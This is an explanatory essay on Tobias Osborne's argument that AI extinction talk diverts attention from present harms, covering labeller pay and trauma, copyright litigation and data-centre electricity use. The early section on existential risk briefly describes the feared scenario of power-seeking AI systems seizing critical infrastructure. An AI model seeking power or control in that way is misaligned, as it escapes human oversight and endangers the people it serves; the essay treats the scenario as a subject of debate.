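# Tobias Osborne's argument that AI doom talk distracts from present harms

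## What Osborne published in January 2026 and how his argument is built

Tobias Osborne is a professor of theoretical physics at Leibniz University Hannover, in Germany, and a cofounder of the science communication firm Innovailia. In mid-January 2026 he published an essay arguing that fear of an AI apocalypse lets technology companies avoid answering for harm they already cause. He wants to apply two long-established legal principles to AI companies. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for damage caused by its defective products, and the duty of care requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others.

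The wording of Osborne's argument comes from Business Insider, which reported on the essay and also interviewed him, so its article mixes what he wrote with what he said in the interview. Later rewrites of the story add points about hiring bias and audits of training data, and say he called AI's projected growth "impossible". Business Insider's article contains none of this, and it would be unfair to attribute these claims to him without the essay's own text to confirm them.

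Osborne took his doctorate at the University of Queensland, taught at Royal Holloway in London from 2005 and moved to Hannover in 2010. He is also a member of L3S, a research centre in Hannover. His profile there, *Prof. Dr. Tobias J. Osborne*, describes two decades of designing algorithms for quantum computers, early work in quantum machine learning, and projects with corporate partners. That training is relevant to the part of his argument about what physics permits a computer to do. Like most people who write about AI, he is an informed outsider on liability law and on how newspapers and regulators divide their attention.

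He also uses the products he criticises. In 2026 he gave a seminar to University College London's physics department on using a swarm of coding agents (AI programs that write and run code over many steps with little supervision) to work on physics problems. *Large Language Models*, a newsletter post by one of his hosts there, quotes him describing these agents as "hyperactive Masters students". The host agrees that they are fast and relentless, but so unreliable that only someone who knows the physics can see where they fail. With such expert checking, they can still be useful. Experts whom the hosts consulted thought that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had made a reasonable start on a very hard problem.

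Osborne concedes that language models, the systems behind chatbots, are valuable for people who struggle with written communication. This is consistent with his remedy, product liability, which is based on the premise that people want the product and determines who pays when it injures someone.

### The fear he is answering

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. People saw nuclear war and engineered pandemics as possible causes before AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil describe an AI debate that moved from expert circles and science fiction into general public discussion, and in which people treat AI as a potentially autonomous agent. They say its central idea is that power-seeking systems might seize control of critical infrastructure, or of humanity itself.

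This idea usually comes with two others, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI. On the usual account, it would produce superintelligence without anyone having to build it directly. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the intelligence explosion in the 1960s, and many people now call it the singularity. Engineers would first build a system that can do AI research about as well as they can. That system would design a better one, which would design a better one again. Progress accelerates if each round makes the next one quicker or larger, but it slows down if each improvement is sufficiently harder to find than the last.

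These were minority interests until ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Eisikovits (2023), in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, described a sharp rise in anxiety in the following months, with executives and safety researchers offering their "P(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI will cause a large-scale catastrophe. The worry peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern neural networks, signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the sentence in her annual address to the European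 Parliament.

Osborne's complaint depends on that list of signatures. Makers of AI had announced that it might kill everyone, and politicians responded by inviting them to discuss the fate of civilisation. Osborne thinks this let the companies avoid the more ordinary conversation a government has with a firm whose products are hurting people, though the announcement can also be read as unusual candour.

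The philosopher Eisikovits had already argued in 2023 that extinction was the wrong thing to worry about. His concern was that AI would change how people understand their own humanity, which nobody can sue over. Osborne focuses instead on damage that a court could in principle measure in money, and the legal half of his argument depends on this.

### The five claims

His argument comes to five claims. The numbering is not his.

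1. **AI does measurable harm now.** Present harms are damage that AI systems, or the making of them, already cause to identifiable people or to the environment. Osborne's examples include the treatment of the workers who label training data, the copying of creative work, the energy that data centres consume, and the spread of machine-written text.

2. **Physical limits rule out a runaway intelligence explosion.** Every computation takes energy and hardware, however clever the program. A system that redesigns itself still has to run on something, so its growth cannot feed on itself without end.

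3. **Talk of apocalypse draws attention and oversight away from present harms.** This is the distraction claim. It covers two things that could come apart, since what the press writes about and what regulators spend their time on are not the same.

4. **Companies gain from such talk.** Governments come to treat them as national-security actors, when they are in fact vendors of products. A vendor has to answer to its customers and the courts. A national-security actor gets briefings, contracts and a good deal of deference.

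5. **Existing product liability and duty-of-care law should apply to AI.** Osborne is asking for the use of rules that already bind the makers of other goods, and his proposal does not wait for a treaty or a new science of AI control.

The first four are claims of fact. Evidence about workers and power stations would settle the first, and physics would settle the second. The third and fourth need evidence about what people and governments would have done if nobody had been talking about extinction. The fifth is a recommendation, but it depends on the factual claim that the old rules can cover this kind of product. Someone could share all of Osborne's values and still doubt that claim.

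### Which claims lean on which

Osborne's claim that the companies should pay doesn't depend on his claim that the apocalypse is a myth, though it is natural to read the first as following from the second.

Claims 1 and 5 would be unaffected even if claim 2 were false and AI systems did begin to improve AI at an accelerating pace. A labeller harmed by the work is no better off because a superintelligence is on the way. Someone who brings a product liability case has to show, roughly, a defect, some damage and a causal link between the two, and a judge can assess these without a forecast about the singularity.

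If claim 2 is false, claim 5 can accomplish less. Liability law works largely by making somebody pay after the damage, and the prospect of paying makes companies careful beforehand. That works badly for a disaster that leaves nobody to sue, or no court able to enforce the judgment. Osborne's remedy would still be a good idea for the harms he lists, but it would be nowhere near a full policy on AI. His physics supports the suggestion that the remedy is enough more than it supports the remedy itself.

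Claim 2 also strengthens claim 3, the distraction claim. By itself, claim 3 is about where attention goes, and whether that is bad depends on whether the danger getting the attention is real. If a runaway intelligence explosion cannot happen, a parliamentary committee wastes the hours it spends on the subject. If it can, the committee is dividing its time between two real dangers, and the argument is then about how much time each deserves, which is harder to win.

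The physics may prove less than Osborne wants it to. "Runaway" can mean growth that never stops, or a very fast rise that stops at some ceiling far above human ability. Finite energy and hardware rule out only the first. The concern of those who signed the 2023 statement depends on nothing stronger than the second, and for some of them not even on that. In the positions that Bareis and colleagues describe, the danger comes from a system that seeks power and can get access to infrastructure, however quickly it became able to do so. A reader could therefore accept claim 2 in full and still worry about existential risk.

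Osborne could fall back on a weaker form of scepticism. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* disputes the forecast of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 predicted an intelligence explosion within a few years. Its writer agrees with him that AI will have a dramatic effect on the world, and that it will before long do research on itself and improve its own algorithms. They disagree only about the explosion, where the writer thinks Aschenbrenner has underestimated two limits, energy and data. Shortages of either could delay an explosion for a long time without making it impossible. Osborne's claim is about what nature allows, so it would settle more if it held, but it is also harder to establish.

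Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays forecast an intelligence explosion and also urged the United States to treat advanced AI as a national-security project. Claims 2 and 4 are logically independent, but his work combines the two things Osborne objects to, and a critic might understandably come to think of them as one.

The distraction claim doesn't depend on the physics, and some people hold it without the physics. AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation based in Berlin, says in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously. It still complains that "superintelligence" gets outsized attention while highly capable models already need urgent governance, and it thinks this weakens the governance of AI. This position includes claims 1 and 3 but takes no view on thermodynamics. It is easier to defend than Osborne's because no discovery about computer hardware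 could refute it, though it still faces the question of proportions.

Claims 3 and 4 are harder to separate, and critics of the industry had treated them as one before. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published a month before Osborne's essay, objected that American and British policy had focused most heavily on large future systems and extreme risks. But a well-staffed government that was very frightened of superintelligence could give AI companies defence contracts and a seat at security briefings while its labour inspectors and competition lawyers carried on exactly as before. Claim 4 would then be true, because the companies had gained, and claim 3 false, because present harms had lost no attention. The reverse could also happen. Talk of extinction might push present harms off the front page and also lead to licensing rules that the companies hate.

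In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) sorts the cynical explanations of the industry's warnings into three. The first is that the companies are advertising how capable their software is, and the second is that they are trying to distract people from near-term harms. The third and most popular is that they want regulatory capture, meaning rules that would leave the field to a few large, well-connected companies. Alexander judges that "all of these stories are clearly false". Osborne's fourth claim doesn't quite match any of them. The benefit he describes is being seen as a guardian rather than a seller, which a company could enjoy without winning more customers or shutting out rivals.

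Osborne's argument also doesn't depend on a conspiracy. The stories that Alexander rejects are about motive, and the evidence against them is largely evidence of sincerity, for instance that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. That is a good answer to someone who calls the warnings a trick, but it doesn't answer claims 3 and 4 above, because a sincere warning can distract from other things as much as a cynical one and be just as profitable. Osborne's language about companies avoiding responsibility does invite the conspiratorial reading, but his argument is stronger without it.

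The last link, from claim 4 to claim 5, is more an explanation than a premise. If the law Osborne wants already exists, he has to explain why it hasn't already worked. His explanation is that officials have put the companies in the wrong category. If he is wrong about that, his recommendation still stands, but the law's failure needs another explanation. Courts may just be slow. Rules developed for products like cars and kettles may also fit badly with software that behaves differently for each user, or with harms that involve no defect, such as a data centre's energy use. These problems would be obstacles to claim 5 even if nobody had ever talked about AI doom.

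## Data labelling and the copying of creative work

Business Insider's summary of the harms Osborne lists includes the exploitation of low-paid data labellers and the scraping of creative work without consent. Both concern how companies obtain the material from which AI systems learn, and both happen before a chatbot has any users. Authors are now receiving money as a result of lawsuits, while labellers have gained much less from theirs.

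### Where people enter the making of a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. This stage needs few labellers, because the text already contains the right answer. The model can then continue a passage fluently but follows instructions badly, so companies hire people to correct that.

OpenAI described its method in 2022 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang and colleagues. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI, an American labelling firm. They wrote sample answers for about 13,000 prompts, which the model learned to imitate. They also ranked sets of four to nine answers that the model had given to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 judgments that one answer beats another, and OpenAI used these judgments to train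 a second program, a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The scores have to fit a simple formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer with a much higher score than the other is almost certain to be preferred. In the last step, OpenAI adjusted the language model until it produced answers with high scores. Although the training relied on the work of only a few dozen people, raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

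Other labellers mark, for instance, what language a text is in or whether it contains an insult. The worst of this work is labelling text for filters. A company that wants its chatbot to avoid describing child abuse trains a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to recognise such descriptions. The classifier learns from examples that somebody has to read and label.

In late 2021 OpenAI gave this job to Sama, a contractor with an office in Nairobi. TIME magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and that the labellers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. They told the magazine they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama disputed this, putting the number at 70 and take-home pay at up to $3.74 an hour. It said the $12.50 also had to cover its buildings, managers and staff benefits.

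Companies usually defend such wages by comparing them with local pay. At the time, a receptionist in Nairobi was entitled to at least $1.52 an hour. By TIME's figures, the most junior labellers earned slightly less than that, and by Sama's, the best-paid earned more than twice as much. The comparison is reasonable for office work but poor for people who spend their shifts reading about the rape of children, because matching local pay does not address the psychological injury.

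### Pay, contracts and injury

AI developers rarely employ labellers themselves. They buy the work from contractors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Sama and GlobalLogic. Some of these pass it on through online platforms, such as Scale's Outlier, where the workers count as self-employed. The contractors can be worth a lot of money. Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in June 2025.

Some data workers in rich countries are also poorly paid. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Communications Workers of America's branch at Google's parent company and the campaign group TechEquity, drew on a survey of 160 American data workers. Their median pay was $15 an hour for a median of 29 hours a week, which comes to $22,620 over a full year. A quarter of them relied on public assistance. They also described unpaid training, time spent waiting for tasks, and no protection for their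 mental health, though they valued the flexibility. The survey is decent evidence that the problem exists in the United States, but it is a weak guide to the workforce as a whole, because a union and a campaign group will probably reach more unhappy workers than a random sample would.

The evidence on psychological injury has the same weakness to a greater degree, because much of it comes from people who are suing. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in 144 former Facebook moderators who had worked for Sama, and judged it severe or extremely severe in 81% of them. The diagnoses became public in December 2024 as part of a case against Meta and Sama. The moderators had been removing posts from a social network rather than training a chatbot, but the material was similar and the employer was the same.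 The labour rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and labellers in countries including Kenya, Ghana and Colombia for *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025), and recorded more than 60 cases of serious harm to mental health.

Neither piece of work has a comparison group, and we can't use either to estimate what share of all labellers come to harm. Most labelling involves nothing disturbing, but the risk is probably not small for the minority who filter violent and sexual material.

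American workers who had used Scale's platforms filed similar complaints in lawsuits in California in December 2024 and January 2025. They alleged that Scale had underpaid them by wrongly treating them as self-employed and, in one case, that it had exposed them to traumatic material without adequate safeguards. Scale denied wrongdoing and said workers could decline such projects. The US Department of Labor was also investigating the company's compliance with wage law, but dropped the inquiry in May 2025.

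A different kind of complaint followed in October 2026. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026) reported an accusation that Scale had spied on the people who train AI systems for it. The privacy group noyb had filed five complaints under the EU's data protection law, alleging extensive tracking by third parties, invasive biometric checks and a failure to give workers their own data. Regulators have yet to test these allegations. The use of data protection law is interesting because it applies whether or not the worker is an employee.

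Labellers have also begun to organise. Kenyan workers founded the Data Labelers Association, and trade unions from several countries launched a global alliance of content moderators in Nairobi in April 2025. But labellers are in a weak bargaining position, because a company that can move jobs to another country overnight has little reason to negotiate. In March 2024, Scale's Remotasks platform shut out workers in Kenya with little warning.

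### The move to paid experts

Data labelling has shifted towards more skilled, better-paid work since TIME's investigation. Once a model writes better than the average rater, it learns very little from that rater's preferences, and developers begin to want people who can judge whether a proof or a diagnosis is correct. Doctors, lawyers and programmers now write difficult problems with checkable answers, along with detailed marking schemes. Mercor, which recruits such specialists, said in late 2025 that it paid its contractors more than $85 an hour on average. Elon Musk's xAI dismissed about 500 generalist labellers in September 2025 and said it would greatly expand its team of specialists.

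A rising average like this can hide wide differences in pay, and pay cuts for some workers. Wired reported in the same month that raters of Google's AI products earned $28 to $32 an hour if GlobalLogic hired them directly, and $18 to $22 if a further subcontractor did. It also reported that more than 200 of these contractors had lost their jobs. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta on which thousands of people had earned $21 an hour, and invited them to join a similar one at $16. There is very little evidence on pay in Kenya or the Philippines since then, and none of it points to a general improvement. Developers most likely added a well-paid class of labeller and left the others' pay roughly unchanged.

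Osborne's charge about labour holds up, with some qualification. "Exploitation" is a moral judgment, and readers who think a job at or above local rates benefits the worker will resist the word. The injuries should still trouble them, because the companies could have reduced the risk with shorter shifts and proper psychiatric care for very little compared with what they spend on computers.

### Why legality depends on separate acts of copying

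Companies collect creative work using crawlers, which are programs that download public web pages. Some have also bought and scanned printed books, some have paid for licences, and some have downloaded entire pirate libraries. The companies then clean the text, break it into short fragments and feed these to the model, a process that makes further copies.

Copyright is fundamentally a right to control copying, so a court may have to consider how an AI company acquired its copy of a work, whether it could lawfully train on that copy, and whether the finished model reproduces the work for users. Any of these acts can be unlawful even if the others are lawful. A company that trained on a purchased novel and one that trained on a pirated file of it could end up with identical models but very different legal liability.

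The companies' main defence in the United States is fair use, which permits some copying without consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. It helps the defendant if the use is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the material. The European Union has a more specific exception for text and data mining. Anyone may copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically, including for profit, unless the owner has reserved that right in a machine-readable form.

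### Bartz v. Anthropic

In 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. It later bought printed books in bulk, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use and very clearly transformative. He found that scanning the purchased copies was also fair use but keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not, and he ordered a trial over the pirated copies. The authors had not alleged that Claude reproduced their books for its users, so he did not need to decide whether that would have been lawful.

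Anthropic then faced possible damages of roughly $360 million to $72 billion. American law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each work where the infringement is wilful, without proof of what the owner lost, and the class covered about 482,000 books. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion. This was about $3,100 a book, or about four times the legal minimum and 2% of the maximum.

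Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes the settlement as the largest known in an American copyright case. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, after rejecting objections that the amount was too small. By then, authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books covered by the settlement (AP, 2026).

Payments from Anthropic's copyright settlement have begun. Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the official site for claimants, scheduled the first for the week of 23 November, at about 70% of each award. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, gives this instalment as $2,203.56 for each of nearly 450,000 works, which implies a full award of about $3,150. Under the default split, a traditionally published author gives half of this to the publisher and keeps a little under $1,600.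 The lawyers for the class receive $101 million, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reported in November that the last $450 million became due within 30 days of Anthropic's stock market flotation.

The settlement is less than 2% of the $81.3 billion flotation, and Anthropic keeps the models. The price of permission is a better comparison. In 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per title for three years of training use, split equally between author and publisher. Anthropic therefore paid less per pirated book than another company had offered for permission, though the settlement only releases Anthropic from past claims and gives it no licence for future use.

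Many authors got nothing from the largest copyright settlement on record. Some of the seven million files were duplicates, but the class also included only books whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. Many foreign authors never register their books there.

### American law after the settlement

Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's view that training is fair use. Other judges don't have to follow it, and they have already begun to disagree. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same district decided for Meta in a similar case because the authors had offered too little evidence that Meta's model harmed sales of their books. He thought, however, that in many cases a flood of competing machine-written books would make training unlawful, if the plaintiffs could prove it.

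Osborne's claim that the harm is measurable is weaker when applied to the copying of creative work. Nobody disputes the lack of consent, but it is very hard to measure what an individual novelist loses when one more novel goes into a training set. The $3,000 in *Bartz* comes from a settlement over piracy, not from a calculation of lost sales.

The first appeal decision came on 29 September 2026, and the AI company lost. Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, had wanted to train a search engine on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its Westlaw service. Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, so Ross used memos that another firm had built from the headnotes. In February 2025, ABA Journal reported, Judge Stephanos Bibas found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use. The appeals court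 in Philadelphia agreed. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which a would-be competitor had used the material for a highly similar purpose.

Ross's engine found existing court opinions and generated no text, so it is a poor guide to cases about chatbots. The court stressed this, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, although lawyers expect others to test the court's reasoning in pending AI cases almost at once. Each side of the wider dispute reads the ruling in line with its interests. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, speaks for copyright owners. Authors Alliance, a writers' group that favours broad fair use, objects in *Third Circuit affirms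 in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, which could plausibly cover a headnote that closely follows a judge's own sentence, nobody can own a form of words if there are only a few ways to express the idea behind it.

Copyright holders are still filing new suits. *Publishers & Authors Sue Google Over Gemini AI Training* (Levine, 2026) describes one that Hachette, Cengage, Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow brought in July over what they say were millions of unlicensed books and articles. As of late 2026, American law is reasonably clear that a company may not build a library from pirate sites. It is also clear, at least in courts bound by the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, that a company may not copy a rival's material to build a similar, competing product. Individual trial judges have ruled on whether training a chatbot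 on lawfully acquired books is fair use, but no higher court has settled the question.

### Munich and London

Two European courts ruled within a week of each other in November 2025, and came to opposite conclusions about what a model contains.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models contain only statistical patterns learned from all the training data, not songs, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. The court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that if anyone can retrieve the lyrics with an ordinary question, the model contains a copy of them, even if that copy consists of numbers. The court also found that the exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it permits the copying that an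 analysis requires but not a lasting copy inside the finished product.

The exception still covers the earlier stages. In December 2025 the appeal court in Hamburg rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, a German non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures while compiling an image dataset. In Germany, a company can therefore collect a work lawfully but still infringe copyright if its model has memorised it.

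On 31 July 2026, GEMA won most of a second case, against the American music generator Suno, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de, Suno may no longer copy the songs or train on them without consent, and must disclose its profits from them. Suno denied copying the songs directly but admitted having used "Forever Young" during development. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, writes that Suno must pay damages, while laut.de reports that the question is not finally settled. Both can be right if the court has found Suno liable and will set the amount once it has seen the accounts. The Suno judgment was not yet final when laut.de reported it, and OpenAI had appealed against the earlier one, so higher courts may still overturn the rulings.

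The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its claim about the pictures the program produced, after Stability blocked the prompts that generated them. That left an argument that importing the model into Britain was like importing pirated goods. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected it because the model did not store copies of Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark point about early versions that sometimes reproduced its watermark. In December 2025 it received permission to appeal on the import claim.

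The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich judges saw lyrics reproduced word for word, while the London judge had no comparable evidence that Stable Diffusion could reproduce particular photographs on request. Still, a developer who trains abroad and blocks the most embarrassing outputs faces little legal risk in Britain. The British exception for data analysis covers only non-commercial research, so training there on unlicensed work would carry real legal risk, which a company can avoid by renting computers in another country.

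AI companies have also responded by buying licences. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI in 2024 was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Warner Music settled with Suno in November 2025 in return for a licensing deal. These agreements may weaken the companies' fair use defence. If companies will pay to train on a work, training on it for free arguably deprives the owner of a sale, which counts against fair use. Bibas accepted that argument in the Ross case, but Alsup rejected it in *Bartz*.

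### Have the companies escaped?

Since 2025, some of the authors and songwriters who sued AI firms under old copyright laws in ordinary courts have won, even while the public argument about extinction continued. This fits badly with Osborne's picture of firms that avoid ordinary accountability because officials treat them as guardians of civilisation.

Ross tried the move that Osborne describes. In March 2026 it told the appeals court that allowing AI training as fair use was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). It later pointed to a statement by the US Department of Justice, which Thomson Reuters dismissed as irrelevant to the defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The court still ruled against Ross. This is only a modest test of the argument,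 because Ross is a single defunct start-up. OpenAI or Google would be more persuasive, and might take the same argument to Congress, where precedent matters less.

Accountability has also been slow and fairly cheap. Anthropic finished downloading its pirated books in 2022, and the authors were first paid in November 2026, when the company was large enough to absorb the cost. A chief executive could reasonably conclude from this that copying first and paying later had been good business. Osborne could fairly call this a failure of deterrence, but slow courts are enough to explain it, so he would need some reason to blame talk of the apocalypse.

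Osborne's complaint is stronger for the labellers, who have received nothing like the authors' settlement. They face obstacles familiar from clothing factories, because the company that profits is in another country and uses a contractor that says the workers are self-employed. Kenya's Court of Appeal partly removed these obstacles in September 2024, when it ruled that Meta could be sued in Kenya over the treatment of moderators it had never directly employed. Osborne's remedy would do little for labellers or authors, since their harm came from how the product was made rather than from a defect in it. Labellers would gain more from employment law that holds developers responsible for working conditions throughout their supply chains.

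## Electricity, water and machine-written text

Business Insider quotes Osborne as writing that the AI industry is inflicting "real harm right now. Today. Measurably." Electricity use is the most measurable harm on his list. Analysts know roughly how much electricity data centres use in total, but much less about what the companies use it for. The harm from machine-written text is far harder to measure.

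### How electricity becomes heat

A data centre is a building full of computers, and practically all the electricity it uses ends up as heat. Transformers and power supplies lose a little as they bring the grid voltage down to the volt or so at which chips work. Inside each chip, billions of tiny switches release some heat every time they turn on or off. The only other energy that leaves the building is in faint signals. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026), a current Nvidia rack of 72 AI chips draws about 130 kilowatts, roughly as much as fifty electric kettles, in a cabinet the size of a fridge.

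Operators have to remove this heat as fast as the chips produce it. Air or liquid carries it away from the chips, and operators then use chillers, which work like large refrigerators, or evaporate water in cooling towers. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site that relied entirely on evaporation would need about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 1.15 litres for Google's data centres. Chillers use more electricity and towers use more water, so a company can reduce its use of one by using more of the other.

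Power stations also consume water, mostly to cool steam. The US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that US data centres consumed about 66 billion litres on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 800 billion more. A company that reports only the water it uses on site may therefore leave out most of the total.

### The totals

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's total and 17% more than in 2024. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, enough for nearly 100,000 American homes for a year.

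Much of the electricity that data centres use has nothing to do with AI, because the same buildings run banking, email and video streaming. Ritchie (2026), in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, puts the consumption of sites that specialise in AI at 155 TWh, or about 0.5% of the world's electricity. The division isn't exact, because ordinary data centres also run some AI. But the specialised sites are growing much faster than ordinary ones, and their consumption rose by 50% in 2025.

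The IEA expects data centres to use around 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand and slightly more than Japan uses today. Shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections make a much higher figure unlikely. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that data centres in the United States used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. Its projection for 2028 was far less certain, ranging from 325 to 580 TWh.

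The usual reply to Osborne on climate, that AI's share of emissions is tiny, is correct. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) gives the IEA's estimate that data centres' electricity use causes 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, about 0.4% of the world's 41.6 billion tonnes. If AI sites use electricity as carbon-intensive as other data centres do, their share is between 0.1% and 0.2%.

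Data centres already cause more emissions than the Netherlands, and the IEA now expects their emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes by 2035, roughly 2% of the power sector's total. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate website Carbon Brief, reports the agency's view that world emissions may have peaked in 2025. If they have, data centres will be one of the sources that slow the decline. Osborne is right to call this a harm, but many other causes of climate change are much larger than AI.

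AI could also save energy, such as by running factories and power grids more efficiently. The IEA thinks well-documented uses could save 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3% of the energy that final users consume. That is far more than data centres use now, but it depends on companies adopting the technology, and Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that adoption is too slow to keep up with AI's energy use. Because the emissions are already happening and the savings may never come, offsetting one against the other would be too generous to AI.

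### From one question to the total

Google's measurements can be used to work out how much of this electricity goes on chatbot questions. Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured the electricity that servers used while running the Gemini chatbot and divided it by the number of prompts. They found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as nine seconds of television. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory that support them for 0.06, and standby machines and the building's overheads for about 0.02 each. The figure leaves out training, the external network and the user's device.

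ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. If each used as much energy as Google's median prompt, the sum is:

0.24 Wh × 2.5 billion = 600 million Wh, or 600 megawatt-hours a day

600 megawatt-hours × 365 = 219,000 megawatt-hours, or about 0.22 TWh a year

This is about 0.05% of what data centres used in 2025. The true figure is probably higher. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people use the chatbot more often over time, so the figure of 2.5 billion is probably out of date. OpenAI's own figure for the average prompt, 0.34 Wh, is also higher, but the company hasn't explained how it arrived at it. The total also depends on the mean energy per prompt, which a few very demanding prompts can pull well above the median.

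The IEA used higher figures, 10 billion queries a day at 1 Wh each, and still reached less than 1% of the total. Agents like Osborne's use more electricity than a single query because each task takes many steps. The IEA roughly estimates that an agent that also reasons at length uses 50 Wh per task for the chips alone, and Ritchie doubles this to allow for everything else in the building.

| Assumed use | Energy each | Per year | Share of 485 TWh |
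|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion chatbot prompts a day | 0.24 Wh | 0.22 TWh | 0.05% |
| 10 billion heavier queries a day | 1 Wh | 3.65 TWh | 0.75% |
| 1 billion agent tasks a day | 100 Wh | 36.5 TWh | 7.5% |

The billion agent tasks are hypothetical, because no company publishes a count. By Ritchie's figures, someone who gives an agent 24 such tasks in a day uses 2.4 kWh, about as much as one tumble dryer cycle. A hundred ordinary questions use about 0.03 kWh. Osborne's swarm of coding agents therefore probably uses far more electricity than most of his readers' questions to chatbots.

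Even the IEA's generous figure for text queries is only about 2% of the electricity that specialised AI sites consume. Ritchie asks where the other 98% goes, and nobody outside the companies knows. Training uses some, but the reported figure for xAI's Grok 4, a very large model, is only 0.31 TWh. The rest presumably goes to video generation, agents, business software, and AI that people never asked for, such as summaries in search results and the ranking of social media posts. The gap doesn't cast doubt on the total, because the IEA bases the total on the number of servers shipped and the power they draw.

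A low figure per question and a large total are therefore both correct. When a company answers a complaint about its electricity use by citing the energy used by one prompt, it describes only a very small part of its consumption. It could settle the matter by publishing its total electricity use.

### Efficiency and clean power

The energy used by Google's median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, according to Elsworth and colleagues. Their method ranks Gemini's models by energy per prompt and takes the average for whichever model serves the middle prompt. Google can therefore cut the figure sharply by moving ordinary questions to a smaller model, even if the hardest questions use as much energy as before.

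Efficiency gains have not reduced total electricity use either. When answers get cheaper, people ask for more of them, and companies can sell services, such as agents, that would once have cost too much to run. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Without the gains, the same amount of AI use would have needed far more electricity, but much of that use would probably never have happened.

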